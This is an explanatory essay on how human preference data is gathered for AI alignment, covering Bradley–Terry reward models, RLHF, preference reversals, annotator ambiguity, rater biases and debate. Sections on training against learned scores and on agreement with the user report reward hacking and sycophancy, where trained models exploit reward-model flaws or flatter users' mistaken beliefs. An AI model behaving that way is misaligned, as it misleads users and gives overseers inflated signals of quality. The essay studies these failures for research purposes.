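# Eliciting human values for AI alignment: why it is hard, and how debate and related methods try to help

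## How can an AI system learn human values by asking people questions?

AI alignment is the task of getting AI systems to reliably do what people want. One common approach treats it as a learning problem. Developers ask people many questions about which actions or answers are better, train a model to predict the replies, and then adjust the AI system until it scores well on that model's predictions. The approach depends on these replies, which can be wrong in ways that collecting more of them does not fix.

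Elicitation means getting people to state or reveal what they value, through questions, comparisons, ratings or discussion. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then researchers at the AI company OpenAI, use "human values" to mean whatever leads people to choose one option over another in each case, after correcting the choice through reflection and allowing for differences between groups. They mean a person's full set of detailed preferences, as opposed to general goals such as happiness or loyalty. They leave aside whether some actions are good regardless of what anyone thinks. Philosophers dispute whether any are, and nobody can yet supply such a standard as a training target.

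### Why written rules fall short

One reason to ask people questions is that their values are hard to write down as rules, even in everyday cases where everyone agrees. Askell argued this in a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference in London, using the rule "do not harm someone needlessly", which nearly everyone accepts and can apply. Pushing a person over while shaking their hand is needless harm, but pushing them to the ground because a car is about to hit them is not. The two pushes may look much the same, and the rule's wording doesn't distinguish them. A programmer would have to specify how to recognise harm, when harm is justified, and what follows in every plausible situation the system might meet. Askell compares this to programming a self-driving car to "stop at stop signs", which engineers can't do until they have trained it to recognise a stop sign.

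Learning values is hard partly because rules about values contain concepts about the world, which a system can also get wrong. Irving and Askell cite Buolamwini and Gebru's finding that several commercial gender classifiers misclassified 1% of white men but up to 34% of black women. Even a perfectly fair rule that mentions gender would give wrong results if the system applied it using such a classifier.

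Developers still write principles. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's public document on how its models should behave. "Be honest" is a good value, the company writes, "but not a complete decision procedure". Honesty can conflict with warmth, for instance, so the Spec adds that politeness does not justify white lies. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new "constitution" for its Claude models, a long statement of the values it wants Claude to have. The constitution reserves fixed prohibitions for a few very high-stakes behaviours and otherwise explains its reasons, since rigid rules can go wrong in situations their writers did not foresee.

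Even a highly capable system needs someone's judgments about how to be "helpful and safe", because this involves tradeoffs on which people differ, and intelligence alone does not determine which tradeoff to make. In mathematics, by contrast, success has an objective test, and OpenAI acknowledges that intelligence can often replace detailed rules there.

### From comparisons to scores

Irving and Askell divide the work of learning from those judgments into three subproblems: finding a satisfactory definition of human values, gathering data that fits the definition, and finding algorithms that learn from the data and generalise to new situations. Their paper concentrates on the definition and the data because both involve uncertainties about people. The two are closely tied. If the definition includes correction by reflection, even a large set of quick, unreflective answers does not fit it.

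People can often judge a case even when they cannot state a rule for it. The usual way to collect such judgments is to show someone two options and ask which is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave this method much of its present form. They wanted to train systems on tasks that are hard to specify or demonstrate, such as controlling a robot whose body is nothing like a human one. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game, then picked the better clip, marked the two as equally good, or said they could not compare them. A typical answer took three to five seconds. In some domains, the researchers found that comparisons were easier for people to give than numerical scores and just as useful. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a movement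 that it is unclear how to score with a hand-written rule.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to a broad range of written requests. Their starting point was GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next piece of text, and the result was InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors and proceeded in this order:

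1. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, using about 33,000 prompts. A reward model predicts how good people would find an output.
3. The researchers trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This stage used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

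The contractors preferred outputs from the largest InstructGPT model to outputs from GPT-3, which is the same size, about 85% of the time. On average, they even preferred outputs from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

A single comparison shows which answer a person preferred, but not why. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, but the label does not show whether they liked its accuracy, its caution or its fuller style. Facts and values are therefore mixed in the data, and the reward model has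 to separate them using many such labels, if it can.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn comparisons into scores, researchers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assigns each option a hidden score, r, and assumes that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the scores are equal, the chance that people choose A is 50%. If people choose A 75% of the time, then 1 + exp(−(rA − rB)) must equal 4/3, so exp(−(rA − rB)) is 1/3 and the gap between the scores, rA − rB, is ln 3, or about 1.10. Doubling the gap to 2.20 raises the chance to 90%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

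Developers typically build the reward model by replacing a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number. For each comparison, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the model scores A 1.10 higher than B, the penalty is about 0.29 when the person chose A and 1.39 when the person chose B. If 75 of 100 people chose A, the total penalty is smallest when the gap between the scores is ln 3, or about 1.10, so training can recover scores from choices by minimising the penalty.

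The predicted choices depend only on the difference between scores. Scores of 5.10 and 4.00 predict the same choices as 1.10 and 0, so a reward model's score has no absolute meaning. A score of 5 means only that people would probably prefer the answer to a lower-scoring answer to the same prompt, not that the answer is good.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's other assumptions. Preferences must be transitive, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A single score must capture everything that matters, and the result of a comparison must not depend on which annotator makes it. Real data often violate these assumptions. For example, the earlier 75% could describe people who all waver between A and B but lean towards A, or a community in which three quarters firmly want A and one quarter firmly want B. The fitted gap is 1.10 in both cases,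 even though people disagree with each other only in the second. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the formula as a convenient approximation, without claiming that human values really are single numbers, and the reward model as a proxy rather than a measuring instrument.

The formula allows for random mistakes. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, so even an enormous gap in scores never predicts agreement above 95%. But the formula cannot correct for systematic error, where people make the same mistake in the same direction. If 75% of people choose A because they misread the question in the same way, the gap is still 1.10, and more data only makes the model more confident in it.

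### Training against the learned scores

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training an AI system in this way to score well on a reward model built from human judgments. The obvious goal would be the highest possible average score. Liu and colleagues explain why developers hold back from that: the system may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model without genuinely improving, a failure known as reward hacking. So developers subtract a penalty for drift and maximise

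average score − τ × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and τ sets the strength of the penalty.

The size of τ strongly affects how much training amplifies a preference. The ideal solution to this problem multiplies the starting model's odds of giving answer A over answer B by exp((rA − rB)/τ). A gap of ln 3, which corresponds to a three-to-one preference among people, triples the odds when τ is 1 and multiplies them by 3 to the tenth power, or about 59,000, when τ is 0.1. The model then becomes nearly certain to choose A over B. That is welcome if A really is better, but if the preference came from a shared bias, training amplifies the bias by the same factor. The penalty is the same in both cases. Fresh comparisons can help. Christiano and colleagues found that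 collecting feedback on the system's current behaviour throughout training kept it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned scores.

Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, which is one reason to use reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI model supplies the judgments. Anthropic developed an early version called Constitutional AI. A model first learns to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which AI feedback based on those principles replaces human ratings.

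Leading developers now combine these methods. Claude models use Anthropic's 2026 constitution to generate training examples and rank possible responses. Anthropic also still pays workers for "preference selection", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI uses several techniques to train its models to follow its Model Spec, and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material used in the later stages of training.

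Outsiders cannot easily tell how much weight each ingredient carries because, as *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes, developers disclose little about the process. An AI judge may also share the faults of human judges. In 2025 OpenAI built a model to rank answers according to the Spec, so that it could compare those rankings with people's. The company warned that it had previously trained this model on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced its rankings. Errors in people's answers can therefore persist even when an AI does the judging.

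It also matters whose answers the system learns from. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and did not claim to have captured "human values" more broadly. These preferences fall even further short of human values as Irving and Askell define them, because people have not yet reflected on the preferences they state.

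### Asking for reasons as well as answers

A question can include an argument to encourage people to deliberate as well as use their intuition. Irving and Askell contrast "do you prefer A or B?" with "do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?". They expect people to answer the first question mainly with fast, intuitive judgment.

Askell's talk includes the question of whether to give medicine or books to a certain family. Someone might choose books and then hear that a child in the family has an untreated infection. Most people would then switch to medicine because they understood the situation better, not because their values had changed. A reward model trained on the first answer would have learned a preference for books over medicine that the person does not hold.

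A system that learns the reasons behind people's answers also needs to ask fewer questions than one that learns answers case by case. Askell points out that once it is known roughly how much people like to eat at a meal, nobody needs to ask whether they would rather eat an omelette or 1,000 hot dogs. In 2018 she thought that teaching values with the methods of the day might take millions or even tens of millions of short human interactions, so the reduction could be large.

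Finding a good argument S is difficult, and a false or one-sided argument can make a person's answer worse than it would have been without any argument. One proposal for finding the arguments that matter is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge.

Irving and Askell propose that alignment could mean matching a person's answer in reflective equilibrium, which is the answer they would settle on if they had access to all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and someone to point out their biases in a way that helped them avoid those biases. Researchers cannot observe this answer directly in an experiment, and Irving and Askell doubt that the concept is well defined for actual human beings. They also do not expect it to remove every disagreement or uncertainty. In their view, an aligned system would recognise where it is uncertain, choose actions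 that are reasonable however the question turns out, and where possible wait for people to deliberate further.

People's actual answers can fall short of the target for at least four reasons. First, people may misunderstand the question or respond more to its wording than its substance. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), a summary of Irving and Askell's paper, mentions that including the word "morally" can change how wrong people judge an action to be. Second, biases, such as favouring one's own group, can push many people's answers in the same direction. Third, people may lack the knowledge or time to answer well. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice may take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law, and designing the best transit system takes more reasoning than one person can do in the time available. Fourth, the right way to treat someone can depend on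 a particular community's customs, so an answer that is accurate there would mislead a system that serves people elsewhere.

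## What goes wrong when people misunderstand the question?

An honest answer can still misrepresent what someone values. The person may read the question differently from whoever asked it, two people may use the same word for different things, or someone may have no settled preference and form one while answering. These cases look alike in training data because each is recorded as a label or a score. A clearer question can help with a misreading or an ambiguous word, but it cannot reveal a preference the person does not have.

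### A judge who misread the question

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an informal debate at OpenAI in which a misreading decided the result. Two people who knew theoretical computer science, one honest and one lying, argued in front of a layperson about whether two complexity classes, P and BPP, are probably equal.

P consists of the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly without random choices or mistakes. BPP consists of those for which some fast program that can make random choices gives the right answer at least two thirds of the time on every input. Running the program repeatedly and taking the majority answer soon makes errors very rare. If the two classes are equal, computers can solve the same yes-or-no problems quickly with or without random choices.

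The debaters could quote a snippet of a mathematical definition from Wikipedia, but could not cite a page that directly answered the question. To stop judges from identifying the liar by how they behaved, the debaters wrote the transcript with little input from the layperson, and the organisers then showed it to several other laypeople. Even the layperson who had been present misunderstood the question and believed the liar as a result. The honest debater could easily have corrected the mistake, but did not know what the judge was thinking. The wording may have contributed, because "probably equal" refers to what experts believe, while the definition of BPP concerns programs that are probably right.

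In the second debate, the organisers let the judge ask questions throughout. The topic was how fast quantum computers can solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any inputs make a logical circuit output "true". The judge asked, for example, whether the question concerned quantum computers in principle, and whether an algorithm had to be fast in every case or only on average. This time every judge identified the honest debater, including those who only read the transcript. But the topic had changed along with the format, and Irving and Askell do not offer the transcripts as data.

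Asking questions also takes time. The debate was limited to 3,000 words, and the instructions allowed each later reader 15 to 20 minutes. A judge who talks with the debaters may pick up clues, such as facial expressions, that AI debaters wouldn't give. Questions help only if the judge suspects a misunderstanding, and a dishonest debater might encourage one on purpose.

Similar mistakes occur in ordinary labelling. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) gives examples in which AI annotators disagreed about safe responses to unsafe prompts, although the task was to label only the response. The paper calls this kind of mistake operational failure and distinguishes it from policy ambiguity, where the instructions do not settle a case. An example of ambiguity is a response that declines to answer but explains how to search for the answer. Annotators can also disagree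 because their values differ, for instance about sexual content, and better instructions would not remove that disagreement.

### One word, several meanings

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* shows how much people can differ in what they mean by the same word. Its two researchers analysed 1,500 written answers from PRISM, the feedback dataset. The respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries, including census-representative samples from the UK and the US. The survey asked them to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave, and to describe in two to five sentences what it should consistently do and what they did not want to see. Answers averaged 40 words.

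One researcher coded every answer against a list of about 50 values, and a second person independently coded a tenth of them. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement seems to have come from the coders having consistent but different interpretations of categories such as "Helpful", which is a version of the problem the study was investigating.

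Truthfulness was the most popular request, at 49%. No other value exceeded 23%. Most people who wanted truthfulness simply asked for facts or accuracy, but those who elaborated wanted different things:

- Some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them form their own opinion.
- Others wanted reliable sources, preferably reflecting expert consensus.
- A smaller group pointed to processes such as peer review.
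- Some wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect.

An answer that reports only the expert consensus would satisfy the second group but could frustrate the first and last. The label "more truthful" doesn't show which meaning the annotator had in mind. Because most respondents did not elaborate, the study is better evidence that definitions vary than of how many people hold each one.

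Annotators may also interpret developers' criteria in different ways. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If these annotators prefer different answers, a developer might conclude that their values differ and build a personalised model for each, when they had only understood the word differently. Asking everyone twice would not reveal this, because a person who always reads "helpful" as "informative" gives consistent answers. Developers would have to interview annotators about how they understand the criterion, or compare how different groups respond to the same items.

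Sometimes the user's request is ambiguous. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found cases where two responses each addressed a different valid reading of a prompt, so annotators could prefer different responses without disagreeing about quality. It also traced disagreements to taste, such as how long an answer should be, and to whether a refusal was appropriate. Vague principles make the problem worse, such as one used in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), that the AI "should be as helpful to the user as possible", which leaves each annotator to decide what counts as help. Unless developers document their guidelines, others cannot easily trace how the wording affected the labels.

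### Preferences formed while answering

People sometimes form a preference only when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment. Psychologists call this "preference construction". The best-known evidence is preference reversal, in which people rank the same two options differently depending on how they have to answer.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets like this one:

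| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95 |
| Riskier bet | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94 |

In their first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Someone who values the safer bet more should choose it and ask more for it. Yet 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

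Lichtenstein and Slovic explain this by suggesting that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down for the odds, but not far enough. On average, people priced the riskier bets $3.56 above the bets' expected value and the safer bets 7 cents below it. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so the size of the prize affects them less.

Carelessness does not explain the pattern. If it did, many students should also have chosen the riskier bet and then priced the safer one higher, but 83% never did so. In another experiment, 14 students played the bets for real winnings and could revise their answers after hearing what they had said earlier. Eleven still reversed at least some of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

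The researchers also showed students how such preferences could lose them points. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of one interview, a student valued a riskier bet at 550 points and a safer one at 400, but preferred to play the safer one. He agreed that he would buy the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer one and sell that for 401. He would then have neither bet and 149 fewer points, and the same trades could be repeated. He accepted the reasoning, but still felt that each answer was right. Of 11 students interviewed, nine eventually changed at least one response and two refused. The interviewer pressed harder when students resisted, so some may have changed their answers more because of the pressure than because they had reconsidered.

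Preference reversals are a problem for the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option one hidden score. The students' choices imply a higher score for the safer bet, but their prices imply the opposite. No pair of scores fits both, so what a system learns depends on which question its developers asked.

People may also answer when they have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one PRISM participant rated the same routine reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that the content offered no plausible basis for a stable preference in 25 of these cases. In another 14, people seemed to weigh real considerations differently each time. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps seeing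 it first as balanced and later as evasive.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers can reasonably train a model on a weak but real preference. They do not want the model to learn variation caused by wording or presentation order.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) adds evidence that annotators may not hold firmly to their choices. In its experiment, 50 people compared pairs of AI-written texts, and four of each person's choices were secretly swapped. Thirty-nine people noticed none of the swaps, and some justified the answer they had not chosen. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so a missed swap does not always mean that the person had no preference. Even so, an explanation collected afterwards is not a reliable check on a label.

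### Ratings against rankings

Developers can ask people to score each answer separately or to choose between two. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared these formats. Annotators rated individual answers from 1 to 7 and separately judged pairs of the same answers, with "equal" as an option. The researchers converted the ratings into rankings, so that a 5 beat a 4, and found that these rankings disagreed with the direct comparisons on about 60% of 500 pairs.

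That figure overstates the conflict. In most of these cases, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14% of all pairs. People also disagree within a single format. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's rankings with the majority view of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". The same scoring gives about 63% agreement between ratings and rankings. Changing the format therefore altered the answers roughly as much as changing the annotator.

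Their test of trained systems gives better evidence that format matters. They trained one reward model on AI-generated ratings and another on AI-generated rankings, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from the same language model. When people compared the chosen answers with a reference model's answers, the rankings-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively. A developer could therefore reach a different conclusion about which training method was better just by changing the evaluation question.

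Later work on AI judges suggests why neither format is always better. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that direct comparison amplifies small and often unimportant differences, such as tone. Separate scores can miss differences. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), one AI judge of speech gave recordings with and without added silence the same score about 85% of the time, but when it compared them directly, it preferred the version with silence only 7% of the time. Developers should want to detect such a preference only if the difference matters to the task.

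Comparisons also require many more judgments as the number of items grows. Comparing every pair among 100 documents takes 4,950 judgments, while scoring each document separately takes 100. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) uses a sampling method that would need fewer than 700.

### What the remedies cost

The obvious response to ambiguity is to write clearer criteria. *VAL-Bench* (2025), a test of whether models take consistent positions on controversial issues, gave professional annotators detailed instructions and examples, and let them ask questions and submit sample labels for review before starting. One rule was that "X is right" and "X is wrong" count as disagreement whatever the reasons given. This preparation takes staff time, and it is easier when the question is about what a text claims than when it is about what is good. Defining "truthful" as "matching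 expert consensus" would make annotators agree more often, but partly by overruling those who meant something else by the word.

Rewording the question takes less work than training people, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries it to get people to judge by the rule that the learning algorithm assumes. Annotators can also discuss unclear cases, as they did for *BenSyc* (2026), a Bengali test of whether models flatter users or tell them what they want to hear. They repeatedly discussed difficult examples and removed those that stayed uncertain. This made the labels more reliable but the dataset smaller, and a model's results on the clear cases that remain may not carry over to ambiguous conversations.

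Irving and Askell suggest that stating probabilities as frequencies may reduce known biases. The safer bet above would become "in 100 plays, you win $4 in 99 of them and lose $1 in the other", for a total gain of $395, compared with $394 for the riskier bet. This makes it easier to see that the bets are worth about the same on average. Using frequencies may not be enough to prevent reversals, which persisted when Lichtenstein and Slovic expressed the odds in thirty-sixths and played the bets on a roulette wheel. It also requires someone to know the frequencies, and doesn't help with questions that do not involve probability.

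Developers can find unstable answers by repeating or rewording some questions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that 17% of people's paired ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points out of 100, although this figure rests on only three pairs of prompts. The less consistent half of annotators also rated content about 13 points less harmful on average, so their inconsistency did not cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. It is not yet known whether removing them produces a better reward model, and every repeated question takes time that could have gone to a new one.

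An "unsure" option lets people avoid inventing an answer. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding "I don't know" to surveys can change the distribution of answers dramatically. The drawback is lost data. In Bansal and colleagues' study, the AI annotator chose a similar option, "equal", for 47% of pairs, and the researchers discarded all of these before training because their method could not learn from them. "Equal" and "unsure" also need separate buttons, since judging two answers equally good is different from being unable to judge them.

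## How do cognitive and ethical biases distort people's answers?

People can understand a question, hold a real preference about it and still answer badly because of bias, a tendency to err in a particular direction. Cognitive biases distort judgments of fact or quality, such as when a confident answer seems more accurate than a cautious one. Ethical biases distort how much consideration people give to others, such as when someone favours members of their own group. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased and context-sensitive judgment among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI, and argue that there has been surprisingly little research on the psychology of these judgments.

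### Fast and slow judgment

Psychologists distinguish Type 1 thinking, which is fast and relies on rules of thumb, from Type 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate. A reader can tell at once that a reply is rude, but has to work to check whether its statistics are right. Irving and Askell want answers that combine the two types, but direct questions are likely to capture mostly Type 1 thinking.

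Raters usually work quickly. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people judged AI responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, taking a median of 47 and 48 seconds per item, excluding long pauses. Explaining their reasons aloud afterwards took a median of 210 and 281 seconds, though speaking is slow, so the difference does not measure how much thinking they had skipped. Still, the judging time included reading the responses, which left little time to check facts. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, argue that annotators look for shortcuts, so they tend to judge more by fluency, which they can see immediately, than by accuracy, which takes effort to check. Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that time pressure pushes annotators towards superficial features.

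Slower methods are not always better. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising attorneys to evaluate AI-written legal documents of three intended levels of quality. When the attorneys chose the better of two documents, they picked the intended one 67% of the time. Scoring documents against a detailed list of criteria identified the better one only 54% of the time and took more than twice as long. However, the better documents were nearly always longer, and a follow-up test suggests that length explains much of the attorneys' success.

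### Why systematic error is worse than noise

If raters make independent, random mistakes, a developer can ask more of them and take the majority answer. This works only if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. The table shows how often the majority is right on a question with two possible answers:

| Number of raters | Each is right with probability 0.7 | Each is right with probability 0.4 |
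|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 2% |

If 101 raters each independently have a 0.7 probability of being right, about 71 are right on average, with a standard deviation of 4.6 votes, so the number almost never falls below the 51 needed for a majority. If the probability is 0.4, only about 40 are right on average, and a correct majority is unlikely. Condorcet's jury theorem describes both cases. Irving and Askell write that majority voting can turn weakly good judgments into strong ones, or weakly bad judgments into worse ones.

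Raters can have good average accuracy even if most of them are wrong on some questions. Suppose each rater has a 70% chance of being right on 90% of questions and a 40% chance on the other 10%. Their overall accuracy is 67%, but the majority of 101 raters would be wrong on nearly all of that 10%. You couldn't tell from the votes which questions those were, because a 60–40 split looks the same whether the majority is right or wrong.

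Training makes these questions matter more. Random errors largely cancel out in the reward model, so a system in training can't exploit them. But when people share an error, any answer that takes advantage of it scores well every time. Optimisation therefore finds bad answers that people reliably overrate, even though nobody told the system to look for them.

The formula for training against a reward model shows how large the effect can be. If 60% of people prefer the wrong answer, the reward model scores it ln 1.5 higher than the right one. With τ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A system that initially gave each answer half the time would then give the wrong one about 98% of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result, but note that training has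 little to amplify if the starting model almost never gives the wrong answer.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users when they need correcting. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in human feedback. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%, but matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. Being more truthful also made a response more likely to be preferred.

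For each of 266 common misconceptions, the same researchers had crowdworkers choose between a reply that corrected the user and explained why, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the mistake. The crowdworkers had no internet access and had not written the mistaken messages themselves. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The model that Anthropic used to score answers when training Claude 2 did worse. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, it scored the sycophantic reply higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions.

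Human feedback is probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, and that some kinds of sycophancy increased during training. But when the researchers used the scoring model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 responses from another model, some kinds decreased.

Later work narrows the claim further, because agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophantic. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to check whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The more agreeable response was preferred in a larger share of pairs than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, and 1.5 in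 Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable.

Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a fact correctly. But the datasets differed sharply on invalid claims about morality or relationships. The preferred response was more agreeable by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and less agreeable by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. The preference for agreement therefore seems to depend on the raters and their task, although the datasets also contain different conversations.

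Even a weak overall preference for agreeing with users can do harm, because training acts on each prompt separately. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Selecting the highest-scoring response from larger sets made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

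Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because they find a supportive reply more pleasant or because they share the user's mistaken belief. They conjecture that if the second explanation is important, bias should be worse when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the responses. Developers could test this by giving the same responses to independent raters.

### Length and confident tone

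The follow-up in *JudgmentBench* tested the effect of length directly. Yang and colleagues kept the excellent document in each pair but replaced the weaker document with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. When twelve attorneys repeated 300 of their earlier comparisons, they preferred the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%. Their expertise evidently did not protect them from the influence of length, though the researchers caution that the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, so the drop is not a pure measure of bias. In medicine, where padding could hide a dangerous omission, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical cases were longer, and that people's preferences were negatively associated with the qualities that matter most for safety.

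Confident wording has a similar effect. Hosking and colleagues instructed language models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, without showing those instructions to the crowdworkers who rated the answers. Separate groups rated overall quality, errors and assertiveness, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of the answers for comparison. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the writing was assertive. They also reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, but this alone doesn't show bias, since better answers may deserve more confidence. The missed errors are stronger evidence because they show crowdworkers judging assertive answers less accurately.

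Hedging is useful when it appears in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), adding hedges only to wrong statements reduced people's acceptance of them from 59% to 34% and did not significantly change acceptance of correct statements. But misplaced hedges made statements seem less correct. A rater who penalises all hedging teaches the system to drop useful hedges too.

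Reward models can also acquire biases that the raters do not have. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more flattering, vaguer or heavier in jargon, while trying to keep everything else the same. On average, these features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with a reward model's (+0.36). One likely reason is that the features often accompany good answers in the training data. For example, when only one of two answers used a list, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time, so the reward model may learn to reward the list itself. Replacing people with AI judges does not solve this, because the AI judges in the study chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

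### Ethical bias and the résumé experiment

Ethical biases are harder to measure because there is often no agreed right answer to compare people's choices with. Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided this problem in an experiment on hiring. They sent around 5,000 résumés in response to real job advertisements and randomly gave them names that sounded either White or African American. Irving and Askell report that the name significantly changed the chance of a response, even though the résumés were otherwise identical. We can recognize this as bias without knowing which applicants deserved an interview, as long as we agree that the name should not matter.

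An AI system trained on such decisions would learn to use the names too. Asking more employers would only measure their shared preference more precisely. In-group bias could have the same effect if most of a developer's raters belong to one group, because each of them would slightly favour people like themselves and the majority answer would be biased towards that group.

Irving and Askell suggest rerunning the experiment with a few steps of debate. The original in effect asked directly, "Should we call back given this resume?" In the new one, two debaters would argue for and against the applicant before the judge decided. A debater who wanted to use the applicant's name against them would have to say so, or rely on an inference from the name that the opponent could point out. The argument might then look plainly racist and put some judges off. The experiment would test whether debate shrinks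 the gap in callbacks between the two sets of names.

The gap could also widen. A judge who likes hearing a prejudice confirmed might accept more arguments for it, and Irving and Askell warn that AI systems could learn to argue in coded racial language because it persuades people. Unlike the original employers, the judges would also know they were in an experiment, and might take more care to seem fair. Irving and Askell did not run the experiment, and it is unclear whether anyone has since.

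### Training, debiasing and choosing raters

Hosking and colleagues suggest using a selected pool of trained and paid annotators. Some evidence from forecasting is encouraging. Irving and Askell note that brief training in probability improved people's predictions for a year or two. But raters deciding which of two replies is kinder never find out whether they were right, as forecasters eventually do. *Aligning to Illusions* proposes having people state their criteria before they choose, which might at least keep length or tone from determining their choice without their noticing.

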